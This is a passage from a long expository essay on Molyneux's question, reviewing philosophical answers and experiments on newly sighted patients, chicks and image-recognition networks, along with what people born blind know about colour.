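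Molyneux himself answered no, because the man knows how a globe and a cube feel but has not yet learned how things that feel that way must look. Locke agreed, partly because he thought that sight itself needs training. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux’s Question*, Locke held that a globe first looks like a flat circle of varied colour, and that we learn by experience to judge it to be a ball of a single colour. Some readers infer that Locke would have said yes if Molyneux had asked about a flat circle and a square. Locke also claimed only that the man could not tell the objects apart "with certainty" at first sight.

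George Berkeley gave a more radical no in 1709. He thought that the ideas we get from sight and touch have nothing in common, so a seen line and a felt line could not be added together to make a longer one. He also thought that sight alone does not show us distance, and that we learn how the look of things corresponds to their feel by moving about and touching them.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered yes, provided that the man knows one of the objects is a globe and the other a cube, and has time to get used to seeing. Leibniz accepted that the images of sight and touch differ, but thought the man could work out the answer from the geometry they share. Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, illustrates this reasoning with the fact that a cube seen face on has four axes of symmetry and a globe has infinitely many.

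Locke wanted to know what a newly sighted man would recognise at first sight, while Leibniz allowed him time and reasoning. In *Many Molyneux Questions*, Matthen and Cohen argue that Molyneux raised more than one question. Much of the modern argument is about which version of the question an experiment has tested.

### What case reports could not settle

In 1728 the English surgeon William Cheselden published an account of a thirteen-year-old boy whose cataracts he had treated. The boy could not judge distances, and said that everything he saw seemed to touch his eyes, as the things he felt touched his skin. Berkeley took this as confirmation of his view. Voltaire, Diderot and others thought it ambiguous, because a patient might fail only because he had not yet recovered from the operation.

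Later reports gave conflicting results. In 1841 Dr Franz described a patient who, when shown a globe and a cube after several days, called them a disc and a "quadrangular figure". In 1903 Dr Ramsay described a man of 30 who told a ball from a brick soon after surgery, moving his fingers as if to feel them in his imagination.

The fullest account is of S.B., whom the psychologists Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace described in 1963 and whose case Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia retell in *Molyneux’s Question and the Semantics of Seeing*. S.B. lost his sight as a toddler and regained it at 52. He could name almost everything in his hospital room and read the time from a wall clock, having long told the time by feeling the hands of a watch with no glass. He could also read capital letters, which he had learned by touch. But at the Science Museum he could not make out a lathe, a tool he knew well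 by touch, until he was allowed to feel it. He then said that now he had felt it, he could see. A crescent moon surprised him because he had expected a quarter moon to look like a slice of cake.

The letters and the clock are weaker evidence for transfer than they look, because S.B. had been able to see as a baby. Surgeons had also operated on his first eye 48 days before the second, so he had been looking at and touching things for about seven weeks before Gregory and Wallace examined him. The lathe doesn't settle the question either, since it is a complicated machine and he may not have been able to see its parts clearly. A useful test needs patients who have never seen shapes, who take the test almost immediately after surgery, and who can see well enough for a failure to count as evidence against transfer.

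### Five patients and twenty pairs of blocks

In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published an experiment designed to meet these conditions. The patients came from Project Prakash, which finds and treats children in India with curable blindness and studies how they learn to see. Such patients are rare in rich countries, where doctors usually treat curable blindness in infancy.

The five patients were 8, 12, 14, 16 and 17 years old. Four were born with dense cataracts in both eyes, and one had clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark, and two could tell where a bright light was coming from, but none could make out shapes. Afterwards, the finest detail they could resolve measured 0.24 to 0.54 degrees, 14 to 32 times coarser than the limit for a normal eye. Held's team therefore used large shapes on a plain white background. The shapes were about 3 to 11 cm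 across and 30 cm away, so they spanned 6 to 20 degrees.

The shapes were 20 pairs of objects that looked like toy building blocks. On each trial, the patient felt or saw one block, then had to pick it out from the two blocks of the pair. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Within 48 hours of surgery, the average scores were as follows:

| First block | Choice between two blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
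| Felt | Felt | 98% |
| Seen | Seen | 92% |
| Felt | Seen | 58% |

None of the five did significantly better than chance at picking out by sight a block they had felt. If every patient completed all 20 pairs, their average of 58 per cent means 58 right answers out of 100, and guessing would give a score at least that high about one time in 15. They may therefore have transferred a little from touch to sight, but not nearly enough to match the 92 per cent they reached by sight alone.

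The team later retested three of the patients with new blocks of a similar kind. All three scored significantly above chance, averaging about 80 per cent. They had had no training between the tests, only everyday visual experience. One took the second test after five days, one after a week and one after almost five months. Commentators often write as if all three improved within five days, but the evidence for rapid improvement comes from only two people.

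Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is "likely negative". They doubted that the patients had learned within days to see blocks as solid objects, because this took months in the group's other work. They thought the patients had more likely learned to match simple features that both sight and touch can pick up, such as corners, edges and curves.

### Had the patients seen the shapes at all?

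The patients' good scores in matching blocks by sight alone were meant to show that their vision was adequate. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, argues that they could have scored well without grasping the blocks' solid shape. The blocks stayed still and the patients stayed seated, so they saw the same block from much the same angle both times and could have matched it by its colour, shadows or rough outline. These cues would not help them find a block they had only felt. For that they needed some grasp of its solid shape, which they may not have had.

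Schwenkler's best evidence comes from Sinha's own group. In 2009 Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues reported on three patients who had gained their sight between two weeks and three months earlier. When shown a shaded drawing of a cube, they took each face for a separate object. If patients still see this way after weeks, Held's patients can hardly have seen a whole block after two days.

This is a serious objection, but it does not fit the retests well. If the patients failed because they could not see solid shapes, and learning to see them takes months, it is hard to explain how two of them succeeded within a week. Presumably they used flat features, as Held's team suggests. In that case, they must have failed earlier because they either did not yet know how a felt corner looks or did not yet see corners clearly enough. We can't tell which from the sight-to-sight scores, because they were already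 close to the maximum on the second day and left little room to show an improvement in vision.

Following Schwenkler's first remedy, the experimenters could turn the block between the first look and the choice to see whether patients still recognise it. If patients recognised the turned block on the second day but failed to match felt blocks with seen ones, poor sight would no longer be a good explanation.

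### Moving blocks, flat shapes and the problem of clever patients

Schwenkler also proposes putting the blocks on a rotating platform, or letting patients walk round them. The idea draws on the case of M.M., who lost his sight at three and regained it at 43. Five months after surgery, he described a drawing of a transparent cube as "a square with lines", but when the drawing simulated a turning cube, he saw a cube immediately. But M.M. had three years of normal sight before he went blind, so his case is a poor guide to how well people born blind can use motion to recognise shapes.

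Connolly (2013), in *How to Test Molyneux's Question Empirically*, makes a related criticism, that we can't assume newly sighted people will understand cues to depth. Connolly prefers another of Schwenkler's suggestions, to use flat shapes, and proposes the raised-line drawings that blind people read with their fingers. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, replies that this moves the difficulty from sight to touch, because blind people are used to handling solid things and find raised-line drawings hard. Cheng says that most blind children make many mistakes even with simple shapes, so participants would need a lot of practice before the operation.

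A thick square or round wooden tile might avoid both problems. The patient could hold it in the ordinary way, and after surgery would need to see only its outline.

Clarke raises a different worry, that a patient might pass the test by reasoning. Someone who has felt a block with many studs could choose the one that looks busier. Simplifying the shapes makes this easier, since a patient who sees four disconnected corners can work out that they belong to the square and not the circle. Critics can therefore dispute either result, by attributing failure to poor eyesight and success to reasoning. Clarke suggests timing patients' answers, because recognition is normally faster than inference.

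Whether a reasoned answer counts as success depends on the question. Leibniz would have counted it, and so, probably, should anyone who mainly wants to know whether knowledge gained by touch is useful to a newly sighted person. But an answer that took ten seconds of thought is weak evidence that a square looks the way it feels. The same distinction between perceiving and reasoning came up with users of The vOICe, and it is no easier to draw here.

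### What newly sighted people can tell us about everyone else

Suppose a sighted woman sees a square tile and then feels it with her eyes shut. If she could not reasonably doubt, even after careful thought, that the two shapes are the same, philosophers say that there is a rational connection between her sight and touch. Gareth Evans argued in 1985 that this connection exists, because both senses place the parts of a shape in relation to the perceiver's body. He thought that newly sighted people's failure to recognise shapes they knew by touch would undermine this view, if they could see the shapes properly. Recognising them would not prove it, because a hard-wired association between the two senses could produce the same result.

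In *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* (2024), E. J. Green argues that even if newly sighted people clearly failed to recognise by sight the shapes they knew by touch, we could conclude little about people who have always seen. To conclude more, we would have to assume that both groups represent shapes in much the same way, except that newly sighted people have not learned any links between the senses. Green calls this assumption the Match Principle and gives three reasons to doubt it.

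The most important finding concerns how sighted people match what they see with what they feel. In an experiment by Simon Lacey and colleagues (2007), people studied four objects made of blocks by sight or by touch and then had to identify one of them. Turning the object by 180 degrees made them less accurate when they used the same sense both times, but made no difference when they switched senses. This suggests that matching across the senses relies on a description of shape that stays much the same from different viewpoints. The brain probably builds this description in the late stages of visual processing, which years of blindness seem to damage most.

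Touch may also differ between sighted people and people born blind. Blindfolded sighted people recognise shapes by touch faster when the shapes are in their usual orientation, such as a rectangle lying on its long side, while people born blind are equally fast in any orientation. Sighted people's visual experience seems to affect how they recognise shapes by touch.

Testing only simple features like edges doesn't avoid the problem either. Newly sighted people may take the shaded part of a ball for a separate object because they can't yet tell the edge of a shadow from the edge of a thing. Nobody can feel the edge of a shadow, so newly sighted people don't know which of the edges they see could also be felt.

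Green thinks that newly sighted people could still help answer the more general question of whether anyone who perceives the same shape by sight and touch must be able to tell that it is the same. One clear exception would show that the answer is no, even if that person is unusual. But we would need to know that the patients saw whole shapes and not just collections of corners and edges.

Green borrows a test for this from research on image-recognition networks. It uses a large square whose sides are made of small curves and a large circle made of short straight lines. Most people immediately see a square and a circle. Networks that could sort ordinary squares and circles tended to classify the curvy square as a circle, apparently because they relied on the small parts. If newly sighted people saw the curvy square as a square but still couldn't match felt shapes with seen ones, the best explanation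 would be that sight and touch can present the same shape without the person being able to tell that it is the same.

Green's explanation of the patients' failure is convincing, and if it is right, Held's 58 per cent is no reason to think that the rest of us had to learn that a coin looks round. An immediate success would be harder to dismiss, because the patients would have managed it despite all these handicaps, though one would still have to rule out reasoning and hard-wired associations.

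### Three children in Ethiopia

Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, tested eight children at a hospital in Ethiopia four to six days after their operations. Two boys, aged 11 and 13, reportedly had cataracts in both eyes from birth. A 14-year-old boy had a cataract in one eye from birth, and the other five children had recently injured one eye.

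The first three boys felt a wooden shape inside an opaque bag, then pointed to the matching shape out of two. The choices were real blocks in some trials and flat pictures on a screen in others. The two boys with cataracts in both eyes each got nine out of ten right. Someone guessing would get at least nine right about once in 90 attempts. The third boy got six.

This appears to agree well with Held's retests, but the children had already had several days of seeing and touching things, so the result can't tell us what they could do at the start. It also isn't certain that the two boys had been blind from birth. One had normal acuity in his left eye five days after surgery, far better than that of any of Held's patients, and the team says that medical records in such places are often poor and that staff may have only the parents' word. But neither boy could perceive depth by combining the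 images from his two eyes, though most of the children with recent injuries could, and this points to an early loss.

The third boy got only six of the ten trials right. His other eye had normal sight, so he had presumably spent fourteen years seeing what he touched and should have found the task easy. His score suggests that something other than a missing link between the senses can lower the scores, and that ten trials per child are too few.

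The two boys also took a geometry test with two of the girls who had injured an eye. Each item had six figures, five of which shared a property such as right angles, and the child had to find the odd one out. The boys averaged 53 per cent and the girls 38; guessing would give about 17. Maimon and colleagues see this as support for the idea that people have geometrical intuitions that don't depend on visual experience. It is interesting that the boys could do this after less than a week of sight. But a child can find a triangle among four-sided figures by noticing that it looks different, without using knowledge from touch, and two children in each group are too few to compare the groups.

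### Chicks that hatched in the dark

Animal experiments can be cleaner because researchers can control everything the animals see and touch. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) reports an experiment on newly hatched chicks, which have mature senses and can walk within hours. A day in the dark does not harm their eyes. Chicks also become attached to objects they meet early in life and tend to approach them later.

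The chicks hatched in complete darkness in compartments that held two wooden cubes, either smooth or with metal bolts sticking out of the sides. After 24 to 30 hours, each chick saw for the first time when it was put in a lit arena with a smooth cube in one corner and a bumpy one in another, both behind mesh so that it couldn't touch them. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached one of the cubes within six minutes. Chicks that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent of their choice time near the smooth one, compared with 45 per cent for chicks that had lived with bumpy cubes (p = 0.004). The difference was already there in the first minute.

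So what the chicks had touched affected how they behaved when they could first see, which Locke and Molyneux thought could not happen in a newly sighted person. The effect is moderate and comes mainly from the chicks that knew smooth cubes. The others spent 55 per cent of their time near the bumpy cube, which is not clearly different from no preference.

Both objects were cubes, so the experiment tested bumpy against smooth, not cube against globe. A bumpy object both looks and feels more varied than a smooth one. A chick that only preferred the amount of variety it was used to would therefore behave the same way, without knowing how the bumps it had felt would look. Two equally complex objects with different shapes would make a better test.

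Even with that improvement, experiments on chicks could not settle the question for humans, because a chick has to find its way about on its first day and a human baby doesn't. They do show that a brain can link touch and sight without any experience of the two together, so such a link need not always be learned. The nearest human evidence comes from studies in which infants felt a smooth or a knobbly dummy in their mouths and then looked longer at one like it. Held's team points out that others have had trouble repeating this result, and Versace and colleagues add that the babies' earlier experience might explain it.

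If human newborns have such a link, people who have been blind for ten years or more may have lost it. In that case, the results from the chicks and from Held's patients are compatible, and we can infer little about one from the other.

### Do sight and touch share a format for shape?

Philosophers use the "format" of a percept to mean the way a perceptual system encodes something, much as the same number can be written in Roman or Arabic numerals. If sight and touch share a format for shape, each should be able to use what the other has stored without translation, and patients who see clearly enough should succeed straight away. The 58 per cent result is evidence against a shared format, but only to the extent that we trust that the patients could see clearly enough on the second day.

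If the two formats had nothing in common, as Berkeley thought, patients would have to learn each pairing of look and feel separately, as we learn which voice belongs to which face. But Held's team used new blocks in the retests, so the patients had generalised, in the sense used for The vOICe, to shapes they had not met in the test.

The most likely explanation lies between these two. Blocks like these have only a few kinds of parts, and a child who handles cups, spoons and toys for five days can learn what the corners and curves it feels look like. To recognise a new block, the child must also match the arrangement of the parts, such as a stud on the left and a flat side on the right. Sight and touch must therefore divide shapes into parts in similar enough ways for a few learned links to apply to many shapes, which requires some common structure but less than a shared format.

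Even the arrangement may need a little learning. Chen and colleagues (2016) watched a three-year-old girl reach for slices of orange when her bandages came off, 16 hours after surgery. At first she reached past them, but after 23 minutes she grasped them accurately almost every time, so she evidently did not have to learn where things are from scratch. This is also the closest anyone has come to testing the part of Molyneux's letter about reaching.

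We would expect such fast learning if people are born with most of the machinery for translating between the senses and only have to calibrate it. This idea is compatible with a negative answer to Molyneux's question. Schwenkler (2015), commenting on Altieri's *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, agrees that innate concepts alone don't predict a positive answer. The senses would also have to share a code from birth, or translate into one automatically.

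The link between touch and sight that patients acquire late may differ slightly from other people's. Crossing your hands makes it harder to tell which was touched first, because your left hand is now on the right. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* uses this effect to study people whose cataracts were removed late, and concludes that they can relate touch to visual space, but that doing so automatically requires early sight.

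Held and colleagues left open whether patients have to see and touch the same things together, or whether practice with each sense separately is enough. An experimenter could let some patients handle objects only with their eyes covered for the first few days, and give others the same amount of looking and handling without that restriction. If both groups improved equally, the two senses must share enough structure for the brain to match them without being shown which look goes with which feel. If only the patients who watched their own hands improved, they had learned the links by association, though evidently a few links are enough.

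## How far does sight develop when it arrives late?

Held's patients learned to match blocks they had touched with blocks they saw after days or months of ordinary looking. Many other visual tasks are harder, such as recognising a friend or seeing that a half-hidden chair is a single object. Many visual abilities develop normally only if the eyes send the right input during a sensitive period, a stretch of early life when the brain is especially responsive to it. These periods differ between abilities, so people who gain sight late develop some skills better than others.

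### What works within days

In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie across a pair of converging lines, like sleepers on a railway track, and the upper one looks longer. A common explanation is that we learn from years of seeing that converging lines recede into the distance, so we take the upper line to be farther away and therefore bigger. Tapan Gandhi, Sinha and colleagues tested this on Project Prakash patients aged 8 to 16, who before surgery could see little more than a hand moving close to the face. According to Scientific American, they saw the illusion 48 hours after the operation, as did sighted children of the same age and background. They also saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

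The usual explanation is probably wrong, because two days is too short to learn perspective. The patients may not have seen any depth in the drawings, since others treated by the same group took the faces of a drawn cube for separate objects. Maimon and colleagues found that the two Ethiopian boys with cataracts in both eyes also experienced such illusions within a week of surgery, and that illusions of line length affected them more than illusions of circle size.

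Colour vision also develops early, though it is not quite normal at first. Children who gain sight late have mature retinas, and according to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, they have good colour vision from the start. But in a 2015 study by Ayelet McKyton and colleagues, patients tested within weeks of surgery needed larger differences between colours to tell them apart than a comparison group did, while those tested more than a year after surgery did not.

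Pitchaimuthu, Sourav and colleagues (2019), in *Color vision in sight recovery individuals*, tested 12 people who were born with dense cataracts and had surgery at ages from four months to 18 years. They asked them to arrange 15 coloured caps in order of similarity. The results did not differ significantly from those of sighted people, while those of four people with inherited colour blindness clearly did. The test is fairly coarse, and anyone who made a mistake could try again, so it rules out a serious loss of colour vision but not a mild one.

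MIT reports that newly sighted people can also immediately recognize the movement of a walking human. Two-day-old babies can distinguish animal-like motion from random motion, so this ability may need very little visual experience.

### What takes months

The ability to divide a scene into objects develops much more slowly. Ostrovsky, Sinha and colleagues describe three patients in *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (2009). The patients saw a still picture as a collection of separate patches. They could make little use of the cues sighted people use, such as an edge that continues smoothly on the far side of an obstacle, or the T-shaped junction where a near object's outline cuts off a far one's. But when an object moved, they could see that its parts belonged together, and motion also helped them learn objects that they could then recognise in still images. Their performance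 had improved after 10 to 18 months of seeing.

It makes sense that motion would help. A brown and white cow in front of a patterned wall is a jumble of patches, but when the cow walks, its patches move together while the wall's stay still. Someone who sees this often enough could learn which kinds of edges and colours tend to belong to one object, and use that to tell objects apart when nothing moves.

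The evidence that the patients improved this way is weaker. There were only three, and the review *Motion perception* notes that the researchers had no firm proof that the patients had been completely blind from birth. The patients also saw both moving and still things every day, so we can't tell whether they would have improved without the motion.

Sinha, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to all the senses in *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization*. Sight and smell have very different spatial layouts, but every sense delivers signals over time, so a brain could organize any of them by detecting which signals occur together. If so, it matters whether people who gain sight late can do the same.

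Gupta, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Early Visual Experience in Cross‐Signal Dependency Detection*, tested it with two flashing discs inside a flashing ring. Participants had to say which disc flashed more in step with the ring or, in half of the experiment, with a series of beeps. Each trial had 50 time slots of 0.4 seconds, and the ring and each disc were active in 20 of them. One disc coincided with the ring in exactly 8 slots, the number expected by chance (40 per cent of 20). The other coincided with it in 10 to 20 slots, depending on the difficulty.

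Fifteen people who had surgery between the ages of 8 and 16, at least three years before the test, chose the right disc 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Twenty-one sighted people, who saw blurred displays, chose correctly 86.6 per cent of the time. The patients did better than chance at every level of difficulty except the hardest, and about equally well with the ring and with the beeps.

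So the patients could detect that signals go together, though not quite as well as sighted people (p = 0.038). The sighted group were nursing students, who had probably spent longer in school than most of the patients, which could explain some of the nine-point gap.

Gupta and colleagues also followed 12 other children from before surgery to a month after it. The children scored slightly above chance before the operation, presumably because they could see large flashes through their cataracts, and did not clearly improve during the month. Since the long-term patients did better, Gupta and colleagues suggest that the skill develops over a longer period. But the long-term patients averaged 17.5 years old and the other group 9.8, and teenagers are probably better at watching flashing discs for 20 seconds. Testing the younger children again in a few years would show how much of the difference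 is due to experience of seeing.

Other abilities do improve with experience. In *Learning to perceive shape from temporal integration following late emergence from blindness*, Orlov, Raveh and colleagues (2021) showed children shapes that moved behind a narrow slit, so that only a sliver was visible at any moment. With time and practice, the children learned to perceive the whole shape.

Piller, Senna and Ernst (2023), in *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion*, found that shortly after surgery patients showed neither the size-weight illusion nor the tendency to match the made-up word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones, but that both appeared within months. Unlike the Ponzo illusion, both effects link shape or size to something outside vision, so it is not surprising that they depend more on learning. Vision and touch also begin to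 merge soon after surgery, and Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, found that some patients reached the ideal gain in precision from combining the two senses within years.

### What stays impaired

Patients' sight remains blurred even with new lenses. Even six months of blindness from birth leaves people less sensitive to fine patterns, and their sensitivity does not improve after the age of seven, according to *Development of pattern vision*, a study of patients who had been blind for much longer. Some finer skills do develop late. In *The Status of Vernier Acuity Following Late Sight Onset*, Vogelsang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that patients acquired some ability to detect very small misalignments between lines, though less than sighted people have.

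Besides blur, patients have trouble combining separate parts into a whole. If you arrange four discs with a wedge cut out of each, most people see a square between them, with edges where nothing is drawn. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had been without patterned vision for more than about five or six months from birth were worse at detecting such illusory edges.

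Something similar happens with motion. In a typical test, some dots on a screen drift in the same direction while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to identify the shared direction. *Biological Action Identification Does Not Require Early Visual Input for Development* reports that people treated for dense congenital cataracts did worse on such a task than three comparison groups, one of which viewed the displays through artificial blur. Yet the same people recognised human actions from their movements 85 per cent of the time, and blur accounted for the small remaining difference from sighted people. So early visual deprivation impairs some kinds of motion perception more than others, and Sinha's emphasis on timing can't fully explain which abilities survive.

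Faces are harder still, and even people treated for cataracts as babies have lasting difficulties with them. The most detailed long-term results come from M.M., who lost his sight at three and was blind for 43 years. Huber, Webster and colleagues (2015) tested him more than ten years after his operation for *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity After More Than a Decade*. Two sighted men of his age did the same tasks with images blurred to match his acuity of about 20/500.

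| Task | M.M. compared with guessing (percentage points) | M.M. compared with sighted men (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a cube or a jumble of lines? | +33 | −31 |
| Are these flat shapes the same, apart from rotation? | +16 | −21 |
| Are these solid shapes the same, apart from rotation? | +12 (not significant) | −20 |
| Is this face a man's or a woman's? | +8 (not significant) | −43 |
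| Is this face happy, sad or neutral? | +11 (not significant) | −34 |
| Name this household object | – | −66 |

Huber and colleagues had given him similar object and face tasks about ten years earlier. Since then he had improved by about 7 points at naming objects and worsened by 13 and 16 points at judging faces, but none of these changes was significant. Brain scans showed no region that responded more to faces than to objects. A region that processes object shape responded fairly normally, which fits his better results with flat shapes.

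S.R.D., an Indian woman who was born blind and had her cataracts removed at 12, did much better than M.M. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* reports that 20 years later she still had poor acuity but was proficient at complex visual tasks. The two differ in so many ways that we can't say why she did better, but her case shows that 12 years of blindness from birth need not prevent someone from learning to recognise what they see.

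Early blindness also has a lasting effect on the brain. In *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*, Sourav, Kekunnaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether the visual cortex of people born blind still responds to sound after they gain sight. They used scalp electrodes to measure the visual cortex's first response to a pattern, which comes 50 to 100 milliseconds after the pattern appears. The 14 participants had been born with dense cataracts and had been able to see for at least three years.

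When the pattern appeared in silence, their response was comparable to that of sighted people. When a burst of noise accompanied it, the researchers no longer found clear evidence of the response. The suppression tended to be stronger when the sound came from the same side as the pattern. Sound did not suppress the response in 29 sighted people or in 15 people whose cataracts had developed later in childhood, so neither the surgery nor the artificial lenses can explain the suppression.

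This is good evidence that early blindness changes how the visual cortex handles sound, and that years of seeing do not fully reverse the change. It is less clear that the change makes people see worse, because everyone in the experiment, including those born with cataracts, reacted faster to a pattern with a sound than to a pattern alone. A useful experiment would test whether these patients recognise faces or objects better in silence.

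### Could a good start be a handicap?

Sinha's group has proposed another reason for some of the lasting deficits. Newborns have blurred vision and see little colour, and their acuity and colour vision improve over the following months and years. The group's "adaptive initial degradation" hypothesis is that this poor start is useful. Babies who can't see fine detail or colour have to learn to recognise things by their overall shape and by light and dark, and they keep these habits as their sight improves. A child who gains sight at ten skips this stage and may come to rely too much on colour and detail.

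The main evidence from patients is *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (Vogelsang et al., 2024), a study of ten children. Months or years after surgery, they recognised clearly fewer objects in black-and-white images than in colour ones, while sighted children of the same age did equally well with both.

Sinha's group then trained AlexNet, a standard image-recognition network, on different sequences of images. A network trained on grey images first and colour images later did well on both kinds. One trained only on colour images, as a stand-in for the patients, did badly on grey ones. One trained on colour first and grey later did worse on grey images than the network that started with grey, so the order mattered as well as the variety.

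Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) combined blur with lack of colour in a second simulation, reported in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*. One network trained on sharp colour images for 200 rounds, and another spent the first 100 rounds on blurred grey images. They then showed both networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled in with the skin of an elephant. The network that started with poor images was much more likely to go by the outline, as people do. Removing less than a quarter of its first-layer filters, those least sensitive to colour, abolished this preference.

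These simulations show that the order of training can produce such an effect in an undamaged system. They are weaker evidence that it does so in children, because the network trained only on colour images had never been shown a grey one, whereas children see a nearly colourless world every evening at dusk. In a later simulation, *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, networks trained only on grey images also performed well when colours changed. So part of the benefit comes simply from exposure to images without colour at some point.

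In *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, Wallis and Martin (2025) dispute the finding about the children. They reanalysed the data and noticed that some sighted children had scored close to 100 per cent, which left them little room to do better with colour. The original analysis compared differences in percentage points. Wallis and Martin used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which gives more weight to changes near 100 per cent. Going from 90 to 95 per cent halves a person's mistakes, and in log-odds it counts about as much as going from 50 to 68 per cent.

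On the new analysis, the data were between 3 and 33 times more likely if the two groups relied on colour equally than if they did not. One referee objected that log-odds are not obviously the better scale, and Wallis and Martin accept that their conclusion depends on this choice. Because the difference between the groups disappears under a reasonable change of scale, it is not a secure basis for a theory. Using pictures hard enough that sighted children make many mistakes would avoid the problem.

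If the difference is real, the patients' blurred sight probably doesn't explain it. In *Color is Not Important for Object Recognition, Even with Low Vision* (Altinordu, Boynton and Fine, 2026), sighted people were asked to find objects in photographs at various levels of blur, and colour made little difference at any level. But these people had a lifetime of practice without colour cues, which the patients lack, according to Sinha's hypothesis.

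The hypothesis also fits colour better than sharpness. The patients start with much better colour vision than a newborn, but their acuity is so poor that many see little more detail than a young baby does. They don't get the sharp images that the networks started with, so their trouble with whole shapes and faces must have some other cause as well.

### Does any of this apply to adults?

Most of these patients gained sight as children or teenagers. *Plasticity of the Dorsal “Spatial” Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* describes the two best-known adults, S.B. and M.M., who recovered colour and simple shapes but had great difficulty with faces, everyday objects and depth. Both had been able to see early in life, S.B. for ten months and M.M. for more than three years, so one would expect them to do better than S.R.D., who was born blind. They did worse, which suggests that the age at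 which sight returns also matters, though three people are weak evidence.

These results don't show that adults can't learn new kinds of percepts, because the patients are learning with a damaged visual system. M.M.'s primary visual cortex devotes less space than usual to the centre of gaze, and its cells respond to unusually large patches of the scene. Huber and colleagues blurred the images for the sighted men to allow for his poor acuity, but those men had learned what a kettle looks like with sharp sight, while M.M. had to learn it from blurred images.

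A better test of whether novelty is the obstacle would send the same kind of information through a healthy sense. Reich and Amedi (2015) came close to this in *'Visual' parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods*. They trained adults blind from birth to use a device that turns images into sound. After about 70 hours, the trainees could separate flat and solid objects in a scene, which people who gain sight late find very hard. The trainees had missed the same early visual experience as the patients, so that alone can't make the skill unlearnable.

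The comparison is not quite fair to the patients, though. The people who learned by sound had lessons, while most newly sighted people go home without any. The trainees could also have worked out slowly where one object ended and the next began, whereas S.B. and M.M. found it hard to make sense of an ordinary room. To separate the effects of damage from those of teaching, researchers could give newly sighted adults the same 70 hours of lessons and test both groups on the same scenes with a time limit.

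## Do people gain new concepts, or new access to concepts they had?

The trainees who learned in 70 hours to separate the objects in a scene by sound had been blind from birth, but they already knew from touch what an object is and that one thing can stand in front of another. Most successes with these devices also involved concepts the users already had. Users of the TVSS knew what cups and telephones were before they felt them on their backs, and the belt wearers knew what north was. So all these people may only have found a new way to apply those concepts.

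A device has given someone a new concept if they can then sort things or draw conclusions in ways they couldn't before, and if a good explanation in words would not have done the same. The second condition matters because trainers usually tell device users a great deal. To apply it, we need to know how much people born blind learn about sight and colour without a device.

### What people born blind know about seeing and colour

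Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand light and colour. He imagined a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and takes "yellow" to be a texture. In another example, a blind man decides that scarlet is like the sound of a trumpet.

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who did not make this kind of mistake. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that Kelli knew that physical things have colours and ideas don't, and that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. She also understood that someone can look without seeing. Blind adults make finer distinctions. They know that staring is longer and more intense than peeking, that a flash is brighter than a glow, and that orange is more like red than like blue.

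Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people learn what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them. They asked 20 adults who were born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, they compared how often the two groups put both in the same pile. They also asked people to describe their piles, and calculated the probability that two words picked at random from the sighted people's descriptions would be the same.

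| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Chance that two sighted descriptions match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 11% |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 17% |
| Colour | 0.35 | 47% |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about the animals' colour. If they had mainly remembered descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour, because it is the easiest feature to put into words. Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who has never touched a robin can work out that it has wings and feathers from knowing that it is a bird.

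The blind group's mistakes fit this explanation. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted people said these animals have bare skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. The same reasoning sometimes gave them a better answer. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and 55 per cent of the blind group said that they do, compared with 20 per cent of the sighted group. But people can infer little about an animal's colour from its kind, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

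Kim and colleagues admit they can't rule out an explanation closer to Locke's. A blind person who hears that an animal is round can connect the word with things they have felt, but can connect "white" only with other words. Perhaps people also rarely mention animals' colours in conversation, though Kim and colleagues know of no evidence for this.

### Colours of things nobody had described

Facts such as which animals are white are fairly arbitrary, and someone could know few of them and still understand how colour works. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this understanding in 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people by asking how likely two lemons, two cars or two stop signs were to be the same colour. Both groups thought that lemons would match because they are natural things of one kind, that stop signs would match because their colour serves a purpose, and that cars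 might well differ.

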